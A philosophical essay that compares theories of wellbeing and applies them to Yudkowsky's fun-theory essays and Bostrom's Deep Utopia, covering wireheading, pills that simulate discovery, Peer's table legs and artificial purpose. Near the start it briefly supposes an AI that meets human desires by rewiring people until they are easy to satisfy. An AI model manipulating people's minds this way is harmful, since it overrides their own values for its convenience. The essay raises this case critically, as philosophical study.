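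Asking people who already have electrodes wouldn't settle the matter either. Sotala imagines someone whose brain has been rewired so that she is in excruciating pain but struggles to stay that way. Her wish to continue doesn't show that she was wrong to fear the procedure. On the Arbital theory, this is because the person's mind before the change sets the standard. A pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right, just as a pill that changed how many apples you thought were on a table would not change the number of apples. An informed-desire theorist can apply this reasoning to wellbeing to answer Heathwood's complacency pill. Satisfying the new desires counts in the machine's favour only if the old self, fully informed, would approve of them.

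Yudkowsky (2004) saw the need for some such rule. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, he warned that an AI told to satisfy human desires as fully as possible would "wirehead" by altering humans until their desires were easy to satisfy. The altered people might feel no special pleasure, because they would only have been changed to want whatever was easiest for the AI to provide.

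## Objective-list and hybrid theories, and what fun theory takes from them

An objective-list theorist thinks that having no friends, knowing almost nothing and never finishing anything difficult are losses, whether or not anybody minds them. If an AI made people want whatever was easiest to supply, and they ended up living this way, she could count those losses against it without asking what their old selves would have thought. But she has to explain what belongs on the list and why.

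### What goes on the list

In 1984 Parfit gave a sample list of good and bad things. The good things included knowledge, moral goodness, using one's reason, developing one's abilities, raising children well and appreciating what is truly beautiful. The bad things included betrayal, manipulation, deception, the loss of liberty or dignity, and some pleasures, such as sadistic pleasure and aesthetic pleasure in something that is in fact ugly. A hedonist can condemn the sadist for what he does to other people, but she has to count his pleasure as good for him.

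*A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) gives a rather different list, made up of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. To test whether something is missing, Fletcher imagines two people with exactly the same goods and gives one of them something extra. If she now seems better off, the extra thing may belong on the list. Fletcher suspects that knowledge seems to pass this test only because goods already on the list are being counted twice. When knowledge clearly benefits someone, he thinks, she has usually achieved something she set out to learn or exercised an intellectual virtue. If he is right, a man who learns the history of his country's government without effort or interest gains nothing from it.

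Critics often call such lists arbitrary, because the theorist cannot say why these things are on the list and others are not. Fletcher replies that every explanation stops somewhere, and that a hedonist would also struggle to say anything informative about why pleasure is good for people. He regards hedonism as an objective list with one item, pleasure. An ascetic who fears that pleasure will corrupt his soul does not want it, but a hedonist still believes that any pleasure the ascetic feels is good for him.

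Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, thinks list theorists can offer more of an explanation. He proposes that the things on the list are all desirable, and that something is desirable if it meets five conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
- The satisfaction it gives them lasts.
- People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it.
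- People miss it badly when they lose it.

Reichlin argues that six goods meet these conditions: friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. Health shows why he includes the last condition, since few people rejoice in it until they fall ill. Revenge does not qualify because its satisfaction is brief, and Reichlin suspects that pleasure as such fails for the same reason, although it is on Fletcher's list. He says that collecting stamps can count as an achievement but counting blades of grass cannot, because a goal needs a recognisable place in human life. He relies on that requirement to exclude the contented grass-counter, although it is not among his five conditions.

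The conditions refer to what people want and enjoy, but Reichlin treats these attitudes only as evidence that something is good. They are reasonable evidence as long as human psychology stays roughly as it is. But if engineers gave nearly everyone a strong appetite for an electrode whose bliss never faded, people would want it, welcome it, stay satisfied with it and miss it terribly if it broke. It would then seem to meet all five conditions. Reichlin could answer that desirability rests on basic features of human nature, which the engineers have changed. His theory would then depend more on an account of human nature than on the five conditions, and would be closer to perfectionism than he wants it to be.

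Perfectionism is the theory that things are good for a person because they develop or perfect her nature. It answers the ground question, while an objective list answers the list question, so a philosopher can accept both. Reichlin admits the two fit together well, but he gives three reasons for keeping them apart. Perfectionists often rely on a contested metaphysical theory of human nature. They tend to hold up one ideal, such as the life of reason, for everybody to pursue. And some of them value only what is unique to humans, but Reichlin thinks friendship is probably good for some other animals too. A list theorist can avoid all three commitments. She can also leave virtue off the list, as Reichlin does because he thinks being good too often fails to make people's lives go well.

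William Lauinger has argued that list theorists need perfectionism to handle cases like this one. Suppose a friend defends you when other people belittle you behind your back. Her loyalty is part of your friendship, so if friendship is good for you, she seems to have benefited you, even though nothing has happened to you. A perfectionist can deny this because you haven't exercised any capacity of your own. Reichlin accepts that you have benefited. He says that if she had kept quiet, she would have been disloyal, and people could reasonably have concluded that she was only pretending to be your friend. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to care whether a machine supplies real friends or convincing imitations, even if the user never finds out.

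### Goods that leave a person cold

A machine that follows Reichlin's list might decide that a woman needs more aesthetic experience and play her string quartets every evening. She understands them but is unmoved by them. If aesthetic experience is good for people regardless of how they feel about it, the quartets make her evenings better for her, which is hard to believe.

Railton called it "intolerably alienated" to suppose that something could be good for a person and yet fail to engage them in any way. Philosophers now call his view the "resonance requirement": whatever is good for a person must be something they could find attractive. The main objection to objective-list theories rests on this requirement, and Fletcher thinks it also explains much of the appeal of desire theories.

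Fletcher answers by listing only goods that involve some positive attitude. A person cannot be friends with someone she feels nothing for, or achieve a goal she never had, so anyone who has these goods cannot be wholly indifferent to her life. Aesthetic experience is not on his list, so string quartets are not a problem for him. He needs to claim only that friendship requires caring about someone, not that it is good because people want it.

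Reichlin objects that this is the wrong attitude. A man may care about his friend's happiness without having any wish for friendship, and may just have found himself in one. Richard Arneson gives a similar example, in which Samantha and a man love each other but she has no positive attitude to the relationship. Fletcher would have to say that the relationship is good for her anyway.

Reichlin responds by predicting that most reasonable people who try friendship, knowledge or autonomy will come to value them, so the feeling of alienation usually goes away. For example, shy people who have never wanted close friends often find that their lives are better with close friends, once someone persuades them to try. Reichlin accepts that a few people will never be persuaded. The prediction is plausible, but it doesn't help the woman listening to quartets if she is one of them.

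Another response is that every theory has this problem. Alwood, in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that any theory of wellbeing must allow people to be alienated from their own good. Fletcher's ascetic illustrates this for hedonism, because he regards his own pleasure with horror. But he at least feels the pleasure, whereas the woman likes nothing about the quartets even while they are playing, so the objection still seems more serious for a list that includes them.

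### Requiring both the good and the enjoyment

We can also avoid the problem by saying that enjoying the quartets would be good for the woman, rather than the quartets themselves. Parfit suggested this hybrid theory at the end of his 1984 appendix, although Heathwood (2020) points out that Parfit did not commit himself to it. In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard attributes the appeal of such theories to the thought that two opposing views each capture part of the truth.

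Several philosophers have since developed the idea, but they differ about which attitude wellbeing requires. A PhilPapers survey of this work includes Robert Adams's view that wellbeing consists in enjoying what is excellent and Richard Kraut's view that it consists in loving things worth loving. Shelly Kagan also discusses the idea in his 2009 article "Well-Being as Enjoying the Good". On all these views, the quartets don't benefit the woman who is indifferent to them, and the electrode doesn't benefit its user unless the bliss is about something worthwhile.

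Hybrid theories rely on G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, according to *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019). The principle is that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. Suppose a discovery adds 1 to a scientist's wellbeing if it gives her no joy, and the same joy without a discovery adds 2. Simple addition would give 3 for a joyful discovery, but a hybrid theorist may give it 10.

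A stricter hybrid theorist sets the first two numbers at zero, so that neither part is worth anything alone. But a hot bath after a long walk seems good for the walker even if there is nothing excellent about it. And a depressed surgeon who saves hundreds of lives but takes no satisfaction in them seems to have something that a depressed man who watches television all day lacks. Brad Hooker has criticised theories that make both parts necessary. Using 1, 2 and 10 avoids these problems, but the theorist then has to accept that the electrode does its user some good, and that enough bliss might make up for the missing discovery.

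The person must also enjoy the good thing itself. A chemist might solve a problem she has worked on for years and feel nothing, then an hour later take a drug that makes her euphoric about something unrelated. She has both achievement and pleasure, but she hasn't enjoyed the achievement. Kagan found it hard to say exactly what the right kind of enjoyment involves.

A hybrid theory satisfies Railton's requirement, at least on the usual reading, because it holds that nothing can be fully good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her. But it does not make her the final judge of what is good for her. If the ascetic enjoys mathematics but is ashamed of enjoying it, a hybrid theorist will still say the enjoyment is good for him.

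### The pill that simulates discovery

Yudkowsky arrived at something like a hybrid theory in 2007, after a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock that he describes in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Stock had predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing, because they would be more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other.

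Yudkowsky's essay argues against the view that everything we value comes down to happiness. He accepts that happiness is involved in most of what we do, but says this isn't enough to establish the view. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing a blog post, his headache goes away, but it doesn't follow that relief from pain was his only reason for taking it, or even his main one. To establish the view, someone would have to show that happiness is the only thing that matters in every decision.

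He then considers the opposite mistake of valuing things that nobody experiences. He thinks a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room has no value if no one ever sees them. He concludes that his intuition requires "both the objective and subjective component to grant full value". A scientific discovery, for example, has full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it.

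The word "full" leaves open that the joy alone is worth something, so the essay fits the numbers 1, 2 and 10 at least as well as it fits the strict version. Yudkowsky is clearer in an essay of January 2009, which imagines a mind that inherited almost all human values but lacked one. A mind that kept the feelings but did not care what they were about would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing either. A mind that did not value experience would make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed. Yudkowsky thinks that either omission would ruin the future, which is close to the strict view that both parts are necessary. But he is judging a whole civilisation, and someone could agree that a future of false discoveries would be a terrible waste while still thinking that each false discovery was slightly good for whoever made it.

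Two more examples in the 2007 essay concern deception. In one, people retreat into holodecks, the simulation rooms of *Star Trek*, and fall in love with what Yudkowsky calls "mindless wallpaper". This would disturb him even if they never knew, and he would not enter one himself even if a pill could make him forget doing so. In the other, a hidden puppet master arranges people's lives. Yudkowsky says he values freedom and cares whether people reached a good situation by their own efforts, even if they could not tell the difference.

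The holodeck example bears more directly on wellbeing than the puppet master example. The holodeck lover lacks something that most people badly want for themselves, so it is natural to conclude that he is worse off. Yudkowsky says that the puppet master's manipulation would affect his judgement of how well humanity had done with its future. That judgement is about humanity as a whole, so it is compatible with thinking that each person's life went well under the puppet master, though his remark that he values freedom suggests he would disagree.

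### A hedonist's reply to the pill

In the comments on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a reader named Toby pointed out that Yudkowsky had shown only what he would choose. Toby agreed that psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately aim at their own happiness, is false. But he thought that hedonism about wellbeing, the claim that only happiness is good for a person, is probably true. On that view, Yudkowsky could fight to avoid the pill and still be better off if someone slipped it into his drink.

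One reason Toby believed this was that nearly everything we want for ourselves makes us happier, and we usually wouldn't want it without the happiness. He suspected that people who say they still would have failed to imagine the case properly and are still including some happiness in it. He also thought that something that never affects our minds cannot make our lives go better. And he worried that preference-based theories count too many preferences. If he and his wife each want the other's life to go well, such a theory might count each of them twice while counting single people once.

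The distinction is a good one, and it means refusing the pill does not refute hedonism. His reasons are less effective against a hybrid theory, because a hybrid theorist also expects us to lose interest in a discovery that would bring no one joy, as Yudkowsky loses interest in the unseen screensaver. To test one theory against the other, we have to take away the discovery and keep the joy, as the pill does. Toby's claim about our minds would settle that case in favour of hedonism, but the claim is Bramble's experience requirement, which people who want to refuse the pill are unlikely to accept.

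Another commenter doubted that the pill would work, because anyone who took it would look for her accomplishment and find none. A pill that also gave her a false memory of a proof would be a small experience machine. But Yudkowsky's objection cannot depend on deception, because it also applies to the simple pill, whose taker feels the joy while knowing that she has discovered nothing.

### Winning by one's own effort

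A year later Yudkowsky applied the same idea to work and games. He started with the prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will fill their time with computer games. Games have difficult parts, so there will be programs to help players through them. It would be simpler to make the games easier, and simplest to give everyone a screen that permanently displays "YOU WIN", which would satisfy a person who only wanted to have won.

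Yudkowsky concludes that a long life needs goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach. He calls a goal "3D" if it is satisfied by how things are at one moment, and "4D" if it depends on how they got there. Curing cancer is a 3D goal. If an alien offers a cure for thirty dollars to someone who has worked on one for twenty years, making friends and learning a great deal, she should buy it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of solving the problem. But once a civilisation has cured its diseases, it will need 4D goals.

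Yudkowsky says that when you run a race, it matters that the other runners are real and could beat you, that you run with your own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win", and that you are conscious throughout. He asks for true effort, true victory and true experience. This adds to the essay about the pill, which mentioned people's own efforts but rested mainly on whether the discovery was real. A runner whose coach secretly slowed the other runners down would still cross a real finishing line first, but Yudkowsky would think she had missed most of what makes winning worthwhile.

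It is hard to say how much of the effort has to be one's own. Yudkowsky observes that runners don't design their own leg muscles, so a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between their designers. When a reader replied that the designers had not designed their own brains either, he answered that he had said "purer", not "pure". A climber who uses an oxygen mask has still climbed the mountain, while one who takes a helicopter to the summit has not. But if one's own share of the effort comes in degrees, so does the value of the achievement, and there is no obvious point between these two cases at which help from a machine spoils it.

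### Peer's table legs

Yudkowsky argues in *Complex Novelty* (December 2008) that effort and reality are not enough either. The essay begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software. He has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. His "exoself", a program that supervises his mind, imposes new vocations on him at random intervals. Before woodwork, he studied the brain for sixty-seven years, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, then made important discoveries in group theory that no other mathematician would ever hear about. Each vocation absorbed him completely at the time.

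Yudkowsky finds this passage "utterly horrifying". He says he might carve one table leg if it taught him something that was not obvious. But the 162,329th cannot teach Peer anything he did not learn from the earlier ones, and a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time. If Peer can alter himself to love carving table legs, he might as well alter himself to love noughts and crosses, and Yudkowsky thinks neither is "a worthy use of a human-level intelligence".

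This case is harder than the pill. Peer makes the legs himself, they are as real as anything else in his world, and he loves the work, so he gets what he wants. Appealing to his earlier preferences doesn't help, as it could for someone whom an AI had altered against her will, because Peer modified himself. An informed-desire theorist could object only if Peer would have rejected the arrangement with more knowledge, and someone who spent sixty-seven years studying the brain presumably understood what he was doing. So when Yudkowsky calls the carving unworthy, he seems to be judging it by a standard that does not come from Peer. An objective-list theorist would do the same, and a perfectionist would be especially comfortable with the phrase about a worthy use of intelligence.

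Some of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed with him about the table legs. One asked whether he wouldn't carve four to make a table, and defended the pleasure of making things without learning from each one. Another said he had misread the novel, since Peer had not run out of better things to do and the exoself had picked carving at random. This is a fair point about the book, but carving the hundred-thousandth leg is no more interesting if the task was chosen at random.

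In the rest of the essay, Yudkowsky asks whether people would eventually run out of worthwhile things to learn. For example, a first Rubik's cube can teach an intelligent beginner general ideas, such as parity and the use of a fixed sequence of moves to swap a few pieces. The second cube is still difficult but teaches much less, so learning uses up some of the fun. A cleverer mind uses it up faster but also has more problems within its reach; no chimpanzee, for instance, can enjoy the idea of parity. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that people should gradually become more intelligent, fast enough to reach new problems but slowly enough to absorb what they have learnt.

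Yudkowsky also uses mathematics to argue that the supply of new challenges may be endless. The Busy Beaver number for N is the longest running time among simple computing machines that have N internal states, start on a blank tape and eventually stop. No program can calculate this number for every N, because such a program would also make it possible to tell whether any machine would ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. So no finite set of methods is enough to find all the Busy Beaver numbers, and larger machines keep requiring new ideas. Yudkowsky calls this argument suggestive rather than conclusive, and admits that a reader might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger machines.

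### Boredom, and whether novelty is only a means

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009) ranks boredom among the three most important human qualities, with sympathy and consciousness. He thinks people should not tire of breathing, which supports everything else they do, or of thinking, which allows for an immense variety of thoughts, but the activities between these two need to vary. Playing the same level of a video game for ever should be boring, even if the colour of a few pixels changes each time.

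In his other essay from that month, Yudkowsky suggests that a mind that lacked boredom but had nearly every other human value might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Every replay could contain love, effort and a real discovery of something the mind had forgotten since the last one. He would still think that future had lost almost all its value.

Some readers replied that novelty matters only as a means to something else. One commenter on the boredom essay said that many people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, and that when they want something new, such as a car, it is often for status. Another described boredom as a signal that what we are doing has not recently helped us towards our goals. On the essay about Peer, a reader argued that the point of studying the brain is to cure disease and develop AI, and asked what use a very large Busy Beaver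 number would be. Another could not see why solving one more irrelevant mathematical problem was better than carving one more table leg.

Yudkowsky replied to part of this. He agrees that evolution gave us boredom as a means, because animals that explored found more food and mates. But people now seek novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception. He also denies that every intelligent agent would need boredom to achieve its goals. A machine built only to make paperclips would search for better methods as long as searching was likely to lead to more paperclips overall, then use the best method it had found repeatedly. If we still care about variety after it has stopped being useful, we must care about it for some other reason.

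This shows that people can want novelty as more than a means, but not that novelty is good for someone who doesn't want it. A contented bowler who has played every Thursday for forty years may have no wish to take up anything else, and it would be strange to tell him that his last twenty years of bowling were worth nearly nothing. Fletcher's test gives a mixed result. If two lives are equally happy and equally useful, but one has far more variety, many people will think the more varied life is better. But they may be imagining being bored in the other life, which the example rules out.

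### Sorting the Laws of Fun

The LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* calls these essays "a concrete theory of transhuman values". *31 Laws of Fun* is the nearest thing they have to a list. About nine of the laws are mainly advice on how to imagine or write about a good future. Most of the others fall into four kinds, although some would fit in more than one:

| Kind | What the laws ask for | One of the reasons given |
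|---|---|---|
| Experience | Novelty, work for the senses and the body, a life that keeps improving, pleasant surprises | Without enough novelty, people get bored |
| Reality of achievement | Making and doing things oneself, finding out truths for oneself, actions with lasting consequences | One great video game after another is not a life story |
| Agency | Planning one's own future, some control over politics, no meddling gods | Most people dislike being overshadowed |
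| Relationships | Dealing with other human minds, no artificially perfect partners, groups small enough to stand out in | Other people are among the most complicated things in anyone's life |

A hedonist could accept the laws about experience as they stand. She could also accept many of the others, including some about agency and achievement, because Yudkowsky often defends them by describing how life would feel without them. For example, he warns that giving people more options can harm them, since they dwell on the ones they gave up, and that an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real even to someone who never takes it.

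Yudkowsky's law against artificially perfect lovers is one of the harder ones for a hedonist to accept. He argues that such lovers would make human existence less complex, which he calls a step in the wrong direction, but he does not claim that anyone would enjoy it less. In his law about making one's own destiny, he also says that people should not be the "sculpted material" of more powerful gods, though sculpted people might be very happy. Together, the laws describe enjoyable lives that also contain real achievements, choices and relationships, which is what a hybrid theorist would recommend. Yudkowsky does not claim that the list is complete. He regrets not having written about humour, and says that a world without laughter would be a sad one.

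### The happy blob

A hybrid theorist who accepted such a list would usually add that the things on it are worthwhile in themselves, but Yudkowsky more often appeals to what people want to be. In the essay about work and games, he asks why the good life should involve doing things at all, when a mind could lie still and experience bliss. He answers that he does not want to become more passive: "A happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become." He refuses to justify activity by saying it is human nature, because he does not think human nature alone justifies anything. He distinguishes human nature, which is what we are, from "humane" nature, which is what we wish we were.

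An informed-desire theorist would give this sort of reason, and it resembles the clause in CEV about being more the people we wished we were. It leaves open what to say about someone who, after careful thought, does wish to become a happy blob. One commenter on the boredom essay saw no reason not to choose permanent bliss once he had met his obligations to others. If the only objection to becoming a blob is that Yudkowsky does not want to be one, that gives the commenter no reason to think he would be mistaken about his own good.

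Yudkowsky could say that the reader would change his mind if he knew more. He could also say that the standard is what humans in general wish to become, and in the January 2009 essay he argues that any standard for improving on human values would have to come from human brains. But with this second reply he would no longer be using an informed-desire theory of wellbeing, on which the standard is the person's own wishes. A reader who wanted to be a blob would then be badly off because other people wanted something different for humanity. An objective-list theorist has less trouble here, because she can say that the blob has no friends and achieves nothing, and that this is bad for him whatever anyone wishes.

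One of Yudkowsky's laws of fun suggests that he does not always think things are good for people regardless of their attitudes. The law says that people should not have to share a playing field with vastly superior minds. He suggests that we could either keep those minds away or change people's emotions so that they don't mind being unnecessary. If mattering to the world were good for people whatever their attitudes, changing their emotions would only stop them from noticing what they had lost. Yudkowsky prefers to change the environment before changing minds, but largely because tampering with minds is difficult and ethically dangerous.

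Despite this uncertainty about what makes things good, fun theory is fairly clear about wireheading, which is enjoyment without its real object or without the person's own effort. The discovery pill gives the joy without the discovery, the holodeck gives the feeling of love without anyone to love, and the "Win" button gives the win without the running. A scientist who really solved a problem and then took a drug to enjoy her success more would not be wireheading, because the drug would add to her enjoyment of something she had done.

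Peer does not fit this description, because he carves every table leg himself and enjoys a real pile of them. We could call him a wirehead only if we also required the object of a pleasure to be worth enjoying. Yudkowsky clearly thinks that 162,329 table legs are not worth enjoying, but Peer wanted to become someone who thought they were.

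## What Deep Utopia counts as good for its inhabitants

Peer also appears in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, which describes a solved world where anyone could live as Peer does. Nobody would need table legs made by Peer or any other human, and anyone who wanted to love carving them could arrange to do so. Bostrom builds the book on these two conditions, that human effort is redundant and human nature is malleable.

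The first condition goes well beyond the end of paid work. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs to machines "shallow redundancy", as Hammerton explains in his review, and considers it a relatively superficial problem. People could respond by developing a culture of leisure, with hobbies, sport, art and good conversation. Under "deep redundancy", machines would make much of the leisure pointless too. If a man gardens because he wants a beautiful garden, machines could quickly make him a better one without his help. Calum Chace, who also reviewed the book, mentions parenting, which robots could do better and which would in any case occupy only a small part of a very long life.

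In Clearer Thinking's 2024 interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, Bostrom compared the everyday necessities people have always faced, such as finding food or paying the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. He asked whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs" or whether something else would give their lives a structure.

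The second condition includes what Bostrom calls "autopotency", which *New Book Summary*, from the website ToSummarise.com, explains as the ability to modify oneself and one's internal states. Together, the two conditions severely test theories of wellbeing. In ordinary life, a woman who learns Italian can order dinner in Rome, enjoys the lessons and achieves something difficult. If a machine can install fluent Italian overnight, she no longer needs the lessons, and we can ask whether they were ever good for her in themselves. If she can also edit her mind, she can enjoy the lessons as much as she likes, or stop wanting to learn anything. Pleasure and satisfied desires then take almost no effort. But editing her mind cannot make it true that she learnt Italian by study, so an objective-list theorist who values that achievement can still say that studying would be good for her.

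Even a solved world cannot satisfy every desire, because some desires conflict. In the interview, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to build again, and no amount of economic growth will satisfy both. An AI could satisfy them only by changing what at least one of them wants.

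### Why pleasure comes first

Bostrom's answer to the problem of purpose has five parts: pleasure, richness of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and social and cultural ties. Before discussing these in the interview, he set aside all the bad things that a solved world could remove, though he thought removing them might be reason enough to want such a world. In the book, for instance, he suggests preventing pain with an "exoskin" of invisible sensors that would pull a hand off a hot plate.

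Bostrom begins his account of what is good for utopia's inhabitants with pleasure, which hedonists count as good in itself. He admits that raw pleasure is "intellectually uninteresting and trite", but says it "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He also thinks that people who look down on a life of pleasure might easily change their minds if they could sample what would be available. Even if they did, that would be weak evidence that they had been wrong. The sample might change their minds by making them crave more, and Berridge's experiments suggest that craving can increase without any increase in pleasure.

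Pleasure also comes first because nothing in the solved world threatens it. The Independent reports that Bostrom calls the five sources "rings of defence" against futility. People don't have to be useful to feel pleasure, so it survives even if every other defence fails. Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten says that inhabitants who can think of nothing better to do can at least live in perfect bliss, and Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss this too quickly. Alexander suggests that people find the idea disgusting because the nearest things they know, such as drugs and pornography, are tawdry. He imagines a walk in the woods that combines a parent's joy at the birth of a first child with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity.

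*New Book Summary* reads Bostrom as saying that hedonism could be sufficient, since future pleasures need not have a bitter aftertaste. "Sufficient" could mean that a life of pleasure would be well worth living, or that pleasure is the only thing good for anyone. Bostrom's remarks support only the first meaning, because he says there are "additional elements that we can add". His earlier *Letter from Utopia* also hints that pleasure is not the only good. Its imaginary author, who lives in utopia, grants that you could say he feels "surpassing bliss and delight", but says these are words for human experience.

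Bostrom goes on to the other sources partly because they win more people over. He asks listeners to picture a junkie on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room, enjoying a superb drug. Then he adds beauty to contemplate and games to play, and observes that the result seems more attractive, at least to many. We can learn from this what people find appealing, but not whether the additions are good for the junkie, who may be perfectly happy without them.

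### Richer experience, activity and golf

Bostrom calls the next source "experience texture", meaning the mental content that accompanies a pleasure. People could take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness. He notes that some traditions conceive of heaven as contemplating God and feeling love and happiness as a result. A hybrid theorist would count such experiences as good in themselves because they combine enjoyment with something worth enjoying. The only reason Bostrom gives is that this seems "perhaps a lot more appealing" than pleasure by itself.

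The hybrid theorist would also want to know whether what the inhabitants take to be truths must actually be true. Suppose one inhabitant understands a correct proof, while another is equally thrilled to think they understand a proof that contains a mistake. Their experiences feel the same, but only the first has real understanding. Bostrom did not discuss such cases in the interview. In the book he expects people to experience virtual worlds as more real than the physical one, but that is a prediction about how those worlds will feel.

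Bostrom thinks people miss a great deal for lack of sensitivity. Chace quotes a line from the book saying that with enough aesthetic appreciation, "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks", and that without it we are like patrol dogs at the Louvre. The dogs are missing something that is really on the walls, and an objective-list theorist would make this point. The duck example is less clear, because a person could be fascinated by noticing more in the beak or by having the feeling of fascination induced.

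 One is to see more in the beak, and the other is to become easier to fascinate.

The third source is activity that people value for its own sake, such as making music or playing a game. An objective-list theorist could put it on her list, and a perfectionist could add that it exercises human abilities. Bostrom asks why the inhabitants could not be active "if we think various forms of activities are intrinsically valuable", but he leaves open whether activities have intrinsic value.

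Activity usually needs a goal, and machines can reach most of the inhabitants' goals for them. Bostrom's solution is artificial purpose, the fourth source. People can adopt goals that restrict how they may be achieved, as a golfer does when she tries to get the ball into the hole using only her clubs. An inhabitant of the solved world could decide to cross a desert on foot, with no help from AI. A desire theorist would count her success as good for her because she wanted to cross the desert in that way. Bostrom recommends artificial purposes because they make activity possible, so he may value them only as a means to activity, the third source. His rule against shortcuts resembles Yudkowsky's demand for true effort, but Yudkowsky is surer that the effort matters.

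Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He imagines a computer that can predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she will lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect training programme, and one of them would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. This is a good objection to sport as a source of suspense, but it is less of a problem for the desert walker, who could know that she will reach the other side and still want to walk there.

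Some people will say that an expedition doesn't count unless they could die on it. Bostrom briefly mentions places without the usual technological protections. This was Alexander's favorite idea in the book, but he asks what should happen if a climber there falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue. She had wanted a real risk of death, and may have known that she would change her mind. Her earlier and later desires conflict, as they did for the man who planned to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but here following the earlier desire would kill her.

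### Purposes that come from other people

Bostrom's fifth source is meant to answer the objection that golf is a made-up purpose, whereas today many things really need doing. In the interview he imagined two people, A and B. A wants B's preferences to be satisfied, and B wants A to do a certain thing without help. This gives A a real purpose, because no machine can do it for her. Arena Magazine's *A solved world* calls this a friend's "gift of purpose". In Alexander's version, which he finds gimmicky, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Bostrom called his own simple example "a bit hokey".

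Bostrom thinks subtler versions are common. For example, if people build robots to perform their community's rituals, they haven't kept up its traditions. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding speech. If a guest has an AI write it, the speech may be excellent and still disappoint the couple, who wanted the guest to think about them. Alexander adds the example of a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her, which nobody else can do for them.

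Bostrom values friendship and other close relationships here because they supply purposes that people did not simply invent for themselves, whereas objective-list theorists would count these relationships as good in themselves. This may be why he is less firm than Yudkowsky about artificial companions. When Greenberg said that conversations with AIs would lose much of their meaning for him if the AIs were not conscious, Bostrom replied that people might eventually stop thinking about the question. He wondered whether the preference for human company was just a habit of his generation, and added that he was not advocating a world of AI companions.

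Bostrom's example of A and B gives him reason to take a firmer position. A's purpose is real only because B has a preference about what A does. If B is a program that imitates preferences without having any, A has nothing to achieve, though she may feel just as needed.

Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls "quiet values". He suggests that urgent needs hide these values as the sun hides the stars during the day. While we are busy preventing pain and injustice, we overlook gentler reasons for action, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. These may be good reasons, but acting on them doesn't necessarily benefit the person who does so. A woman who tends her great-grandfather's grave every week may be doing something fitting without benefiting from it. Bostrom is discussing what could be valuable in a solved world, which is a wider question than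 what is good for its inhabitants.

### Boredom, boringness and feeling useful

Chace reports that the inhabitants of Bostrom's utopia could abolish boredom but not boringness. He gives Bostrom's example of Peer, who isn't at all bored by his carving but whose life is still boring. Bostrom therefore judges interest by a standard that doesn't depend on how interested anyone feels. In the book he predicts that "objective interestingness" will probably peak around the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps stay very high for a decade or so, and then fall far below anything in recorded history, because people or machines will already have made the most important discoveries.

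Bostrom suggests that life after the peak need not be worse for people. He writes that interesting times are often horrible to live through, and that an uneventful future could be a great place to live. The residents of a city, for example, would rather have a quiet summer than a siege, even though a historian would find the siege more interesting.

Bostrom makes a similar point about tea. A person might exhaust what interests her in Shakespeare after some decades of study, but the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much to her as one she drank a century before. That is one more than the number of table legs Peer carved, which horrified Yudkowsky. Bostrom seems content with the tea, but the two views are not exactly opposed, since tea is a small part of a day and carving was Peer's whole occupation. Still, Bostrom allows that a pleasure can keep its value without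 teaching anybody anything new.

The first of several hypotheses in *Deep Utopia* about why people care about interest is much like Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation of boredom. Bostrom also agrees with Yudkowsky that people can come to value for its own sake what they first valued as a means, and calls such values "motivational flywheels". These values can persist after they stop serving their original purpose, but that doesn't settle whether they should.

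Purpose can likewise mean feeling purposeful or actually having a purpose. A drug could make a retired nurse feel indispensable even though the hospital no longer had any patients. It would not give her a purpose as Bostrom described it in the interview, which is something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. In the book he says that mature neurotechnology could easily banish feelings of alienation, so he does not think that feeling purposeless is the deepest problem. Alexander says explicitly that people with engineered bliss and meaning would feel happy and fulfilled, and that the worry would be that their feelings were "objectively wrong and contemptible".

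A hedonist would not share that worry, but Bostrom takes it seriously enough to discuss theories of meaning in life at length. Chace notes that if meaning were only a feeling, people could get it by adjusting their psychology, and a life of what the legal scholar Richard Posner calls "brawling, stealing, over-eating, drinking and sleeping late" might count as meaningful. Bostrom turns instead to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. According to Hammerton, Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. The inhabitants of a solved world could not do this, because machines would produce the value without them. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good.

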